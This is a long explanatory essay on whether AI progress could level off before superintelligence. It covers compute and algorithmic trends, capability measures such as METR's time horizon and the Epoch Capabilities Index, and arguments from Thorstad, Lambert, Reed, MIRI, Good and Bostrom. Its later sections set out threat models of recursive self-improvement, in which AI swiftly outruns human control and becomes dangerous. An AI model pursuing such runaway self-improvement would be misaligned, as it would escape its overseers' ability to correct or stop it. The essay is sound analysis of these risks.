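# Could AI progress level off before superintelligence? Momentum, lead times and the difficulty of stopping at a chosen level

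## What a plateau would mean and what drives AI progress

An AI plateau is a lasting stop, or a sharp slowdown, in the growth of what AI systems can do. The systems discussed here are general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which companies train on huge amounts of text and other data. These models can write software, work through mathematics or carry out long jobs on a computer with little help. Their abilities have grown fast for a decade. If that growth continues long enough, it leads to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

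Some people expect or hope that AI progress will level off before superintelligence, at systems that are useful without being dangerous. Others think too much growth is already on its way for that to happen. Both groups talk about a "plateau", but they often mean different things. Their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how companies make a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

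### Three things people call a plateau

AI progress would hit a technical ceiling if new models were hardly better than old ones even though companies kept spending and adding chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind of how AI might develop after it reaches human level, describes several ways this could happen. Developers may run out of good training data. Large neural networks trained with today's methods may never reach human-level intelligence. Models that learn from human writing may be limited to human concepts. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science, however much of it, would have worked out general relativity. Training also needs a score to improve, and nobody yet knows how to build a test of general ability that still works once the system being tested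 is better than its examiners.

A shortage of inputs can look the same from outside. The methods still work, but companies cannot get enough chips, electricity or capital to keep scaling them up. Progress slows, perhaps only until somebody builds the missing factory or power plant. In practice, technical limits and shortages are hard to separate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which progress stalls by 2030. The possible causes include a technical one, weaker returns from larger training runs, and a financial one, a drop in investment. The report compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at 500 knots. Concorde later flew at more than twice that speed, so the plateau had at least as much to do with cost as with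 physics.

People might also stop AI progress on purpose, because a company, a government or a group of governments decides that AI has gone far enough or is moving too fast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has called for a slowdown, though one well short of a plateau. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, and added that progress would still seem fast.

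A deliberate stop would happen while further progress was still possible, so judging whether one is likely requires evidence about people: who has the authority to stop, who would notice a breach, and what a rival would gain by carrying on. Technical limits or shortages would slow progress even with companies pushing as hard as they can, so forecasts of them rely on trends, engineering and supply chains. The counter-forces that Genewein and colleagues list also differ by obstacle. They expect more research and construction to counter scarce data or power, but economic pressure and international rivalry to counter a deliberate slowdown.

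Nobody chooses where a technical ceiling falls, so it may or may not be at a safe level. People who stop AI progress on purpose have a level in mind, but they can miss it. Momentum is the capability growth that would still happen after a decision to stop, because companies have already ordered, built or started running the inputs that produce it. Overshoot is the capability gained between when somebody wants a stop and when it takes effect.

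### What goes into a better model

Computation, or "compute", is the easiest input to count. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train one model. Inference is running a trained model to do work. Installed compute is the total computing capacity of the AI chips in place at a given time. Each company divides its capacity between serving customers and research compute, which is the share used for experiments and training new models. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of what AI companies spend on compute goes to research and development.

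Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% range 4× to 6×), according to *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Growth has been a little slower over longer periods, at 4.4× a year since 2010 in Epoch AI's data and about 4× a year over the last decade according to Genewein and colleagues. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise about 3.5× a year and the chip performance a dollar buys rises about 1.49× a year, which multiply to about 5.2×.

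The world's supply of AI chips grows more slowly than that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Training compute has outpaced the chip supply partly because training runs get about 1.4× longer each year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and partly because leading companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, because a company's share of the world's chips cannot pass 100%, and a run longer than about nine months stops making economic sense when a later start would allow better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

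Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less computation. One way to measure it is to track the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2012 the program AlexNet set a record at recognising images, and the computation needed to match its score has since fallen by about 3× a year. Genewein and colleagues attribute such gains mostly to many small changes that add up, with the occasional larger breakthrough. For recent models they cite a higher figure of about 6× a year, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2× to 6×.

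Algorithmic progress depends on research labour, the work of thinking up changes, writing the code and interpreting the results. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast from a small research group, splits this labour into two skills. Coding determines how quickly a team can set up an experiment, and "research taste" is the ability to choose which experiments to run and learn the right thing from them. Both depend on research compute because ideas have to be tested, and faster coding helps less and less once the team is waiting for chips. Compute therefore contributes to progress both through the training run itself and through the experiments that make later runs more efficient. AI models now do part of the labour too, and researchers are still trying to measure how much this speeds up the work, most recently in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration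 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Data is also an input, and training sets have grown about 2.5× a year, but forecasters often assume that data keeps pace with algorithmic progress and do not model it separately.

Effective compute combines the hardware and the methods into one number: training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. Each year chips deliver 1.5× more computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows 2.5×, and better algorithms make each unit of computation go 3× as far:

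1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10× a year and call it conservative. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, which is roughly their 4× for training compute. Using Epoch AI's 5× instead, with the 2× to 6× range for algorithms, gives 10× to 30× a year. The 2.5 in the formula is growth in spending. It is separate from the 2.5× for newly added chip capacity, which already includes improvements in chips. Because the factors multiply, growth continues even if one source of it stops. If spending stayed flat, the other two factors would still give 4.5× a year, at least until researchers ran short of compute for experiments and algorithmic progress slowed too.

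Effective compute can grow exponentially while AI ability grows only at a steady rate. This happens if each equal step in ability requires multiplying the inputs by the same factor again. If ability is instead proportional to the inputs, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and anything in between.

### From chip order to release

To develop a new model, a company first needs hardware. It orders chips, which a manufacturer has to make, and the company or a partner finds a site with enough power and builds a data centre. The lead time of such a project is the time between starting it and being able to use it. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5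 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Because of lead times, a company that decides today to grow faster than planned has to wait for the extra chips and buildings. A government that tries to limit computing by blocking new orders also has to wait, because chips and buildings ordered earlier keep arriving.

Once the chips are running, researchers use many of them for experiments, typically on small models, to find out which changes to the data or training method are worth applying to a big one. Next, in the main run, or pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous set of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026, described this stage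 as needing only a moderate amount of compute. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training have started to match and even overtake pre-training in compute use, so the training process is changing quickly, including which stage uses the most compute.

At this stage the company has a working model that nobody outside can use. Its staff test the model, add tools and filters, and use it on the company's own code and experiments. Bengio and colleagues call this use internal deployment and note that outsiders know very little about it. The company may release the model to the public later, but while customers are trying it, the company's researchers are already working on its successor. Internal models therefore tend to be ahead of public ones by the time spent on testing plus any training done since. Outside measurements come later still. METR, for example, typically needs at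 least one or two weeks to run its main test on a model.

One proposed rule, a waiting period, applies to this stretch. It would bar a company from using a new model to help build its successors until a set time has passed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) discusses a version Amodei proposed in November 2026, with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

How soon a stop takes effect depends a good deal on which stage of AI development it applies to. If companies stop ordering chips, data centres already under construction can keep filling up for a year or two. Halting training runs takes effect immediately, but the chips remain available to anyone who resumes training.

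### How researchers measure capability

Judging whether progress has levelled off requires a way to measure it. One measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure in detail. Researchers first pay specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks, and record how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. The researchers fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and find the length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

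An AI with a two-hour horizon can handle tasks that would take a capable person new to the project about two hours, though agents usually work several times faster than people. It cannot do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tests cover self-contained tasks, mostly in software, with answers a program can check. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved around a third, always failed another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

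Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. METR published its newest figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In a news report on that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) gives a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, but adds that the models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement. The update also introduced much longer tasks. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the older set.

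The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) to compare models over time. No one benchmark covers the whole history, because old ones become too easy and new ones start too hard. Ho and colleagues' method gets round this by linking benchmarks that have been run on some of the same models. Those models' scores show which benchmark is harder, and a statistical model then places every benchmark's difficulty and every AI's ability on one scale. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores.

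The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Models without that feature had gained about 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous one. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's own figures. The index has climbed in a fairly straight line while effective compute multiplied each year. That fits the less dramatic of the two possibilities that Genewein and colleagues leave open, at least on this scale.

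Forecasters use milestones to describe levels of AI that no system has reached yet. The AI Futures Project defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as AI that fully automates AI research and development. Despite the name, its research taste need only match that of the top human researcher. Top-expert-dominating AI comes later. It equals or surpasses top human experts in virtually every field and can automate nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence is beyond both, and the group requires it to lead the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional.

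Genewein and colleagues instead define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. If individual models stopped improving at about human level while the supply of compute kept growing, companies could run millions of copies and organise them into teams. If those teams worked well enough, they might count as superintelligent by this definition, even though each model was still at about human level.

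## The case that progress will level off on its own

AI progress could slow down without anybody deciding to slow it. Some people expect the inputs to run short, because each improvement costs more than the last and at some point investors will stop paying. Others expect progress to continue, even quickly, but only in work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and so never to produce general superintelligence. People often conflate these views, but recent evidence has weakened one much more than the other.

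### Each gain costs more

When Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026, the computation for a frontier training run cost about $500 million, and they expected the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.5× a year, a $500 million run would cost about $6 billion after two years, $21 billion after three and $260 billion after five. Meanwhile, capability has risen by about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each 14-point gain has cost very roughly 3.5 times as much as the one before.

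Continued AI progress depends on investors believing that the next step is worth the cost. Meta has announced plans to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure, and OpenAI $500 billion. Bengio and colleagues regard investment on this scale as a bet, since consumers on average still have little trust in AI and many businesses are struggling to use it well. If the revenue does not come, companies may cut back sharply. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow a great deal, and further gains would depend mostly on better algorithms. A cutback could also lead to further cuts, because less impressive models would give investors less reason to return.

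The expert panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford-run project that assesses the field every five years, reached a similar view of scaling in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling, the use of ever more compute and data, with the chief advances of the past five years, and thinks scaling is now running into limits on both. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel finds new high-quality data scarce and the compute for frontier models too expensive. The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way" and finds no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or company returns.

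Constantin's headline is gloomier than the panel's view. The panel thinks further progress will come from a change of method, to better algorithms, longer reasoning and more compact models. It also says the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did if the current pace continues.

Other figures on the economics are mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI data, reports that AI companies' revenue is growing at historically fast rates while their spending on compute and infrastructure reaches record levels. It estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, so little of that value reaches the companies paying for the chips. Quartz, a business news site, cites an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that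 AI has added 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Investors can tolerate such a small gain for years because they pay for expected profits, but they probably won't do so indefinitely.

Physical shortages may add to the financial ones. According to Constantin, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the week before the AI100 panel published. Epoch AI also expects lead times to slow scaling as projects get bigger. Still, Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting a hard limit in energy, chips or data. So for the next few years, the shortage argument depends mainly on whether people will keep paying.

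### Ideas get harder to find

Money also buys less progress if good ideas are becoming scarcer. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes this argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will get better at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that the history of research mostly counts against it.

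Thorstad draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They describe growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 35% a year (in continuous terms). Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Each researcher's productivity has therefore fallen to about an eighteenth of what it was, a decline of roughly 7% a year. If the industry had kept its original number of researchers and their productivity had fallen just as far, growth would have dropped from 35% a year to about 2%.

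The same could happen in AI. The field has added researchers and chips for their experiments at a rate it cannot keep up indefinitely. Thorstad also worries that even large gains in the inputs may bring only small gains in ability. In fields such as computer chess and weather forecasting, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce roughly steady improvements in performance.

Thorstad also thinks that supporters of runaway growth have defended it badly. David Chalmers, a philosopher who takes the idea seriously, has argued that small differences in intelligence can make large differences to what somebody can design. His example is Alan Turing, who was only modestly cleverer than an average person on any absolute scale but helped invent the computer. Thorstad answers that high returns at one point are weak evidence of high returns after many rounds of improvement, when the easy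 discoveries are gone. Anyone who predicts many such rounds has to explain why the returns would stay high.

This seems right but incomplete, and the Turing example is thin support for such a large conclusion. But the chip figures also show that an industry can hold its pace for four decades by adding people. AI systems that do research would add the equivalent of a great many researchers at once, though whether they could add enough is disputed, and the technologist Ramez Naam is among those who doubt it. Thorstad is also arguing against sustained acceleration, and his argument gives little reason to rule out an AI coming to surpass the best humans at nearly everything through steady growth.

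### Fast progress in work that can be checked

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, does not expect a slowdown. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he says many researchers at AI companies believe AI will soon be better than them at their own jobs because they are watching the models get much better at engineering. He agrees about the improvement in engineering, and expects models to be superhuman within a few years at running software across large numbers of chips.

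Much of this engineering can be measured by a single number, such as how much text each chip processes per second during training or how much a finished model costs per answer. An AI agent can change the code, see whether the number improves and try again. Lambert notes that companies have often cut the cost of serving a model by 10% to 30% after announcing its price. He thinks agents will take such savings close to the limits of the hardware, and that designing chips and models together could later bring further gains of orders of magnitude. He even finds it reasonable to expect AI to automate pre-training research within two or three years, at least the parts that involve designing present-day models and choosing their data.

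Lambert does not think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature". Agents make it easier to test ideas, so good ideas become the bottleneck and programming skill matters less. He thinks AI may benefit the economy a great deal by becoming cheaper and more widely used, without developing economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. This position is fairly bold because it accepts most of what people at the AI companies predict about their own work and rejects only the conclusion they draw from it.

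*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a reason why the conclusion might not follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed starts from the premise that AI systems get good at what they have had the chance to practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI and describes each task as a week's work by one engineer to fix a single observed failure. Reed thinks that if progress in coding automatically brought general ability, companies would not need to buy skills one at a time.

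AI systems also have very little to practise on for most jobs. Programmers' work is recorded as code, whereas the text about running a company or negotiating with an armed group is mostly description and advice. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. A common reply is that future models will learn from far fewer examples, as people do, but Reed answers that this does not help if there are no relevant examples.

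Reed sees two problems with simulating the missing experience. First, a system cut off from the world cannot check whether it is improving at a job or only at the test for that job. Even in software, he writes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test in which models fix problems in real programs. Second, some of the information does not exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will want until they choose, so even a very intelligent simulator would have nothing to copy. Reed takes this point from Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that markets bring together knowledge no planner has.

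Humans manage in unfamiliar situations because they learn as they go, and an AI might do the same. Reed doubts that automated researchers could perfect such a learning method in isolation, because they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which version works. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because researchers could test a method on many invented problems, and it might carry over to real ones well enough to begin learning there. The argument is strongest for work that depends on what other people decide, such as sales or politics, and weaker where known physical laws determine the outcome and good simulators exist.

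Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and expects the world to look very different within 50 years. He thinks it will come slowly and expensively, by putting AI to work across the economy and collecting what it learns. This has already begun. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week, although those people's employers may not want to share the most useful records with an AI company. Reed's argument is therefore mainly about how quickly and how visibly superintelligence will arrive.

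Whether progress levels off depends a good deal on how quickly companies can turn messy work into tasks a model can practise. Lambert reports that researchers consider many of the practice tasks they buy to be poor, but he thinks the faults are clearly fixable. If AI agents learn to build good practice tasks cheaply, training models one skill at a time could still cover a lot of the economy in a few years. But the agents would have to recognise good work in fields where they cannot yet do it themselves.

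### AI on Epoch AI's own work

Developers may train their models for benchmarks, and benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid both problems by giving AI models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather the context and use the tools themselves. Graders then mark the results by hand, to the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

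Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round, published in October 2026, with 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

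The kinds of mistakes the models made matter more here than the averages. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A system that does this would judge its own progress poorly, which is Reed's worry about AI that improves itself in isolation.

Lambert and Reed can fairly claim this as support. Two models with nearly the same benchmark score were 17 points apart on real work, so benchmarks don't measure something that matters to an employer. But the test covers a handful of tasks at one small research group, and a model that scores 82% against a demanding rubric could be doing most of the job and leaving the rest to a good editor. The gap can also narrow. Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% between two versions of the same model. When Anson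 Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, first tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task, but he predicted this would change by the end of the decade.

Some of the unevenness is much more basic. Stanford HAI reports that on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people were right 90.1% of the time. Models from the same generation won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Reading clocks is probably not a lasting limit, since it is the sort of specific failure a developer can fix with a week's work, but Reed's point is that the developer has to fix it separately.

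### The plateaus of 2024 and 2025

People have announced a plateau before. In November 2024, the technology news site *The Information* reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and might be no better than earlier models at coding. A few days later, Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pre-training runs had levelled off. One suspected cause was a shortage of fresh, high-quality text.

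Doubts about progress returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it less impressive than they had hoped. In the *New Yorker* article *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that larger pre-training runs had stopped producing big leaps, and that companies had turned to post-training, which improved existing models in narrower ways. On this view, AI tools would improve gradually over the next few years, and most of the grander predictions would fail.

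The 2024 reports about Orion seem to have been accurate. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it was a smaller advance than people had once expected. But progress continued through reasoning models, the first of which was already public when the reports appeared. GPT-5 later outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI also continued to pursue larger pre-training. Its *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to big bets on both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

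Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, spans both episodes. Long Phan and colleagues selected questions that leading models got wrong, and when they published the set in early 2025, the best score on all of it was 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The newer model could use tools, which makes the gain look larger, but hardly enough to explain a rise of 66 points.

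The Epoch Capabilities Index is more useful for judging the second episode. GPT-5, the supposed disappointment, scored 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 174. This is a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in about 15 months, or 19 a year, which is somewhat faster than the longer trend. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about two and a quarter hours to about a working week.

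Expert forecasts were also too cautious. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experts gave even odds that by 2030 AI would score 75% on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on its hardest tier. In the OECD's scenario for a stall, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably. By METR's measure, the best models can already do longer tasks, so if progress stopped now, it would stop at a higher level than in that scenario.

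This record refutes the claim that AI had levelled off in late 2024 or in mid-2025. It should also make people slower to infer a plateau from a disappointing model, since a company can be running out of gains from one method while another is just starting to work. The narrower claim that pre-training was giving weaker returns at the time still holds, but those weaker returns mattered less than people thought.

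The funding argument also survives, because it is untested. Investors did not pull out after either disappointment, so there is no evidence about how much progress would continue if they did. Thorstad's view also holds up fairly well. He would predict roughly what has happened, which is steady gains on an index from inputs that multiply every year, and the past two years have not shown that inputs can keep growing at that rate.

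Nearly all of the gains come from tests with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence against Lambert's position or Reed's. A possible exception is ARC-AGI-3, on which OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a high score suggests some ability to learn in new situations. But the games still have fixed rules and a clear way to win, unlike running a company.

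The boundary of what AI can do has moved before, though. Smith reports that the AI100 panel counts mathematics, software development and the creative industries among the fields that people once thought were beyond AI's reach. Anyone who now places the boundary at checkable work should be able to name a result that would prove them wrong. Lambert's forecast meets this standard fairly well, because superhuman work of real economic value in a field other than mathematics or coding would count against it.

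### The reply on data, power and money

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI therefore has reason to hope for a plateau, but it does not expect one. It answers the shortage argument in *But won’t we run out of data*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

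MIRI points out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, so much greater efficiency is possible in principle. A data shortage would hold companies back only until somebody found a method that needs less. MIRI similarly argues that general intelligence does not inherently need a power station, since a human runs on about 100 watts. It adds that leading AI hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year, and cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

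Those two rates are more persuasive than the comparison with the human body. Halving every eight months means that the same computation goes about 2.8 times as far each year. Multiplying by 1.4 for the hardware gives almost 4, so a company with a fixed supply of electricity could still increase its effective compute about fourfold a year. Frontier companies have been growing faster than that, and some of their algorithmic gains came from experiments that needed more chips. A power shortage would therefore slow them down, but it would not be nearly enough to stop them.

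*But won't we run out of data* contrasts AI's current funding with the "AI winters" of the 1970s to the 1990s, when governments withdrew support after poor results. AI now has paying customers and private backers. ChatGPT brought in $3.7 billion in 2024 and was projected to bring in $12.7 billion in 2025. MIRI concludes that the old pattern of public money, no results and decline is over.

This is the weakest part of the reply. Private investors can pull out too, as they did in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and much of the industry failed as a result. Revenue of $12.7 billion is impressive for a young product but small compared with a $500 billion construction plan. MIRI is more convincing when it points out that today's systems work and people pay for them, which would give a smaller industry some income after a crash.

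MIRI concedes that AI techniques may still hit "some sort of wall", which would give humanity a respite before superintelligence. In MIRI's view the respite would be temporary, since people are proof that greater efficiency is possible and it expects researchers to find it eventually. But researchers can know that a better method exists without knowing how long it will take to find. Throughout the AI winters, they knew that a human being running on 100 watts could do what their programs could not, but they took decades to make much use of that knowledge.

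## The case that momentum carries AI past any safe stopping point

A technical ceiling or a funding crash would stop AI at a level nobody had chosen. If neither comes soon, people would have to stop AI themselves, and do it in time. Some people expect luck and decision both to fail. Their argument is spread over sixty years of writing, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nothing makes human-level ability a natural stopping place for AI.
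2. The range between AI that is very useful and AI that is dangerous may be narrow.
3. Clear warning signs come late, when AI is already near the dangerous end of that range or past it.
4. A stop takes time to take effect, and AI keeps improving in the meantime.
5. So AI progress is unlikely to end inside the range, either by luck or by a late decision.

The claim about human level is mostly empirical, and the history of chess, Go and mathematics bears on it. The claim about delays is also empirical, although the time governments would need for an agreement they have never tried to reach is a forecast. Whether warnings come late is a factual question, but researchers could settle it only once they knew where the danger had begun. The claim that the range is narrow is largely a judgement, because it depends on what counts as dangerous and how much risk people will accept. The conclusion is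 a judgement about probability that combines all of these claims.

AI progress is unlikely to stop in the safe range by luck if it has no natural stopping place and the range is small. A late decision to stop fails if the warnings and delays together use up the rest of the range. Showing that human level is not a ceiling therefore does not establish that a deliberate stop would fail.

### Why AI would not stop at human level

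The oldest version of the first premise comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

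Good had an economic reason for not expecting AI to stop at human level. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a bad buy, but thought that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent, so nobody would pay for the ordinary one and stop there.

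Good offered no calculation, and current figures don't suggest that so large an improvement could be bought so cheaply. If ten times more effective compute adds about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling it adds about four, slightly less than Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the previous record. A weaker version of his point still holds, because a company that can sell the work of a human-level AI has good reason to pay for a better one.

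Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compared AI progress to a train that would probably "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put his reasoning into a rough equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or AI systems put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimisation power to grow when AI was around human level, at first because the field would attract much more money and many more researchers, and later because the AI would do more of the work itself.

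He also thought recalcitrance might fall at just that point. If AI had lacked only one key insight, finding it might take a system from below human level to far above it. An AI that could read as well as a ten-year-old, only much faster, might master the Library of Congress in weeks. There might also be a "hardware overhang", meaning that enough computers already exist to run vast numbers of copies of the new system.

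The reading example fits today's models poorly, because they had read a large part of the internet long before they could do a week's work and so have already had most of that gain. Bostrom also noted that scaling up a program a thousandfold is cheap if it runs on a PC but not if it needs a supercomputer, and frontier models are expensive to scale. The point about copies holds up better, because the chips that trained a model can then run many instances of it. Bostrom thought it was hard to predict how difficult improvement would be at human level.

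MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best scientists because computers have several advantages over brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, computers can hold far more in memory, and engineers can redesign an AI even after its release. The width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow, but engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times more computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. The essay also cites DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which went in three days from knowing nothing about Go to being able to beat any human.

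Genewein and colleagues also consider a plateau near human level unlikely, at least for large groups of AIs working together. They expect limits on effective compute to determine where progress ends, and those limits have no particular connection to human ability.

Critics of MIRI tend to accept this much. The blogger Peter McCluskey (2025), in *Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, disagrees with MIRI about how hard it is to make AI safe, but agrees that there is no ceiling at human level and thinks many people reject the idea because they dislike it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, but finds that the strongest sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction.

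AI progress has not levelled off at human level, but AI has often taken years to get well past it, and people could use those years to stop. MIRI's essay *The Problem* originally said that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the online discussion of the essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, objected that this was false for chess, Go, mathematics and essay writing. A commenter who defended the essay's main point agreed with him about the history. Chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s and took about 40 years to become far better than anyone, and Go programs took about eight.

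### How narrow the range is, and how late the warnings come

The idea of a narrow range comes partly from a picture that Eliezer Yudkowsky drew and Bostrom borrowed. In it, the "village idiot" and Einstein are at almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds, so an AI might take decades to reach the first and then pass the second very soon afterwards. But the gap that matters here is between useful and dangerous AI, which need not be the same size as the gap between a foolish person and a clever one.

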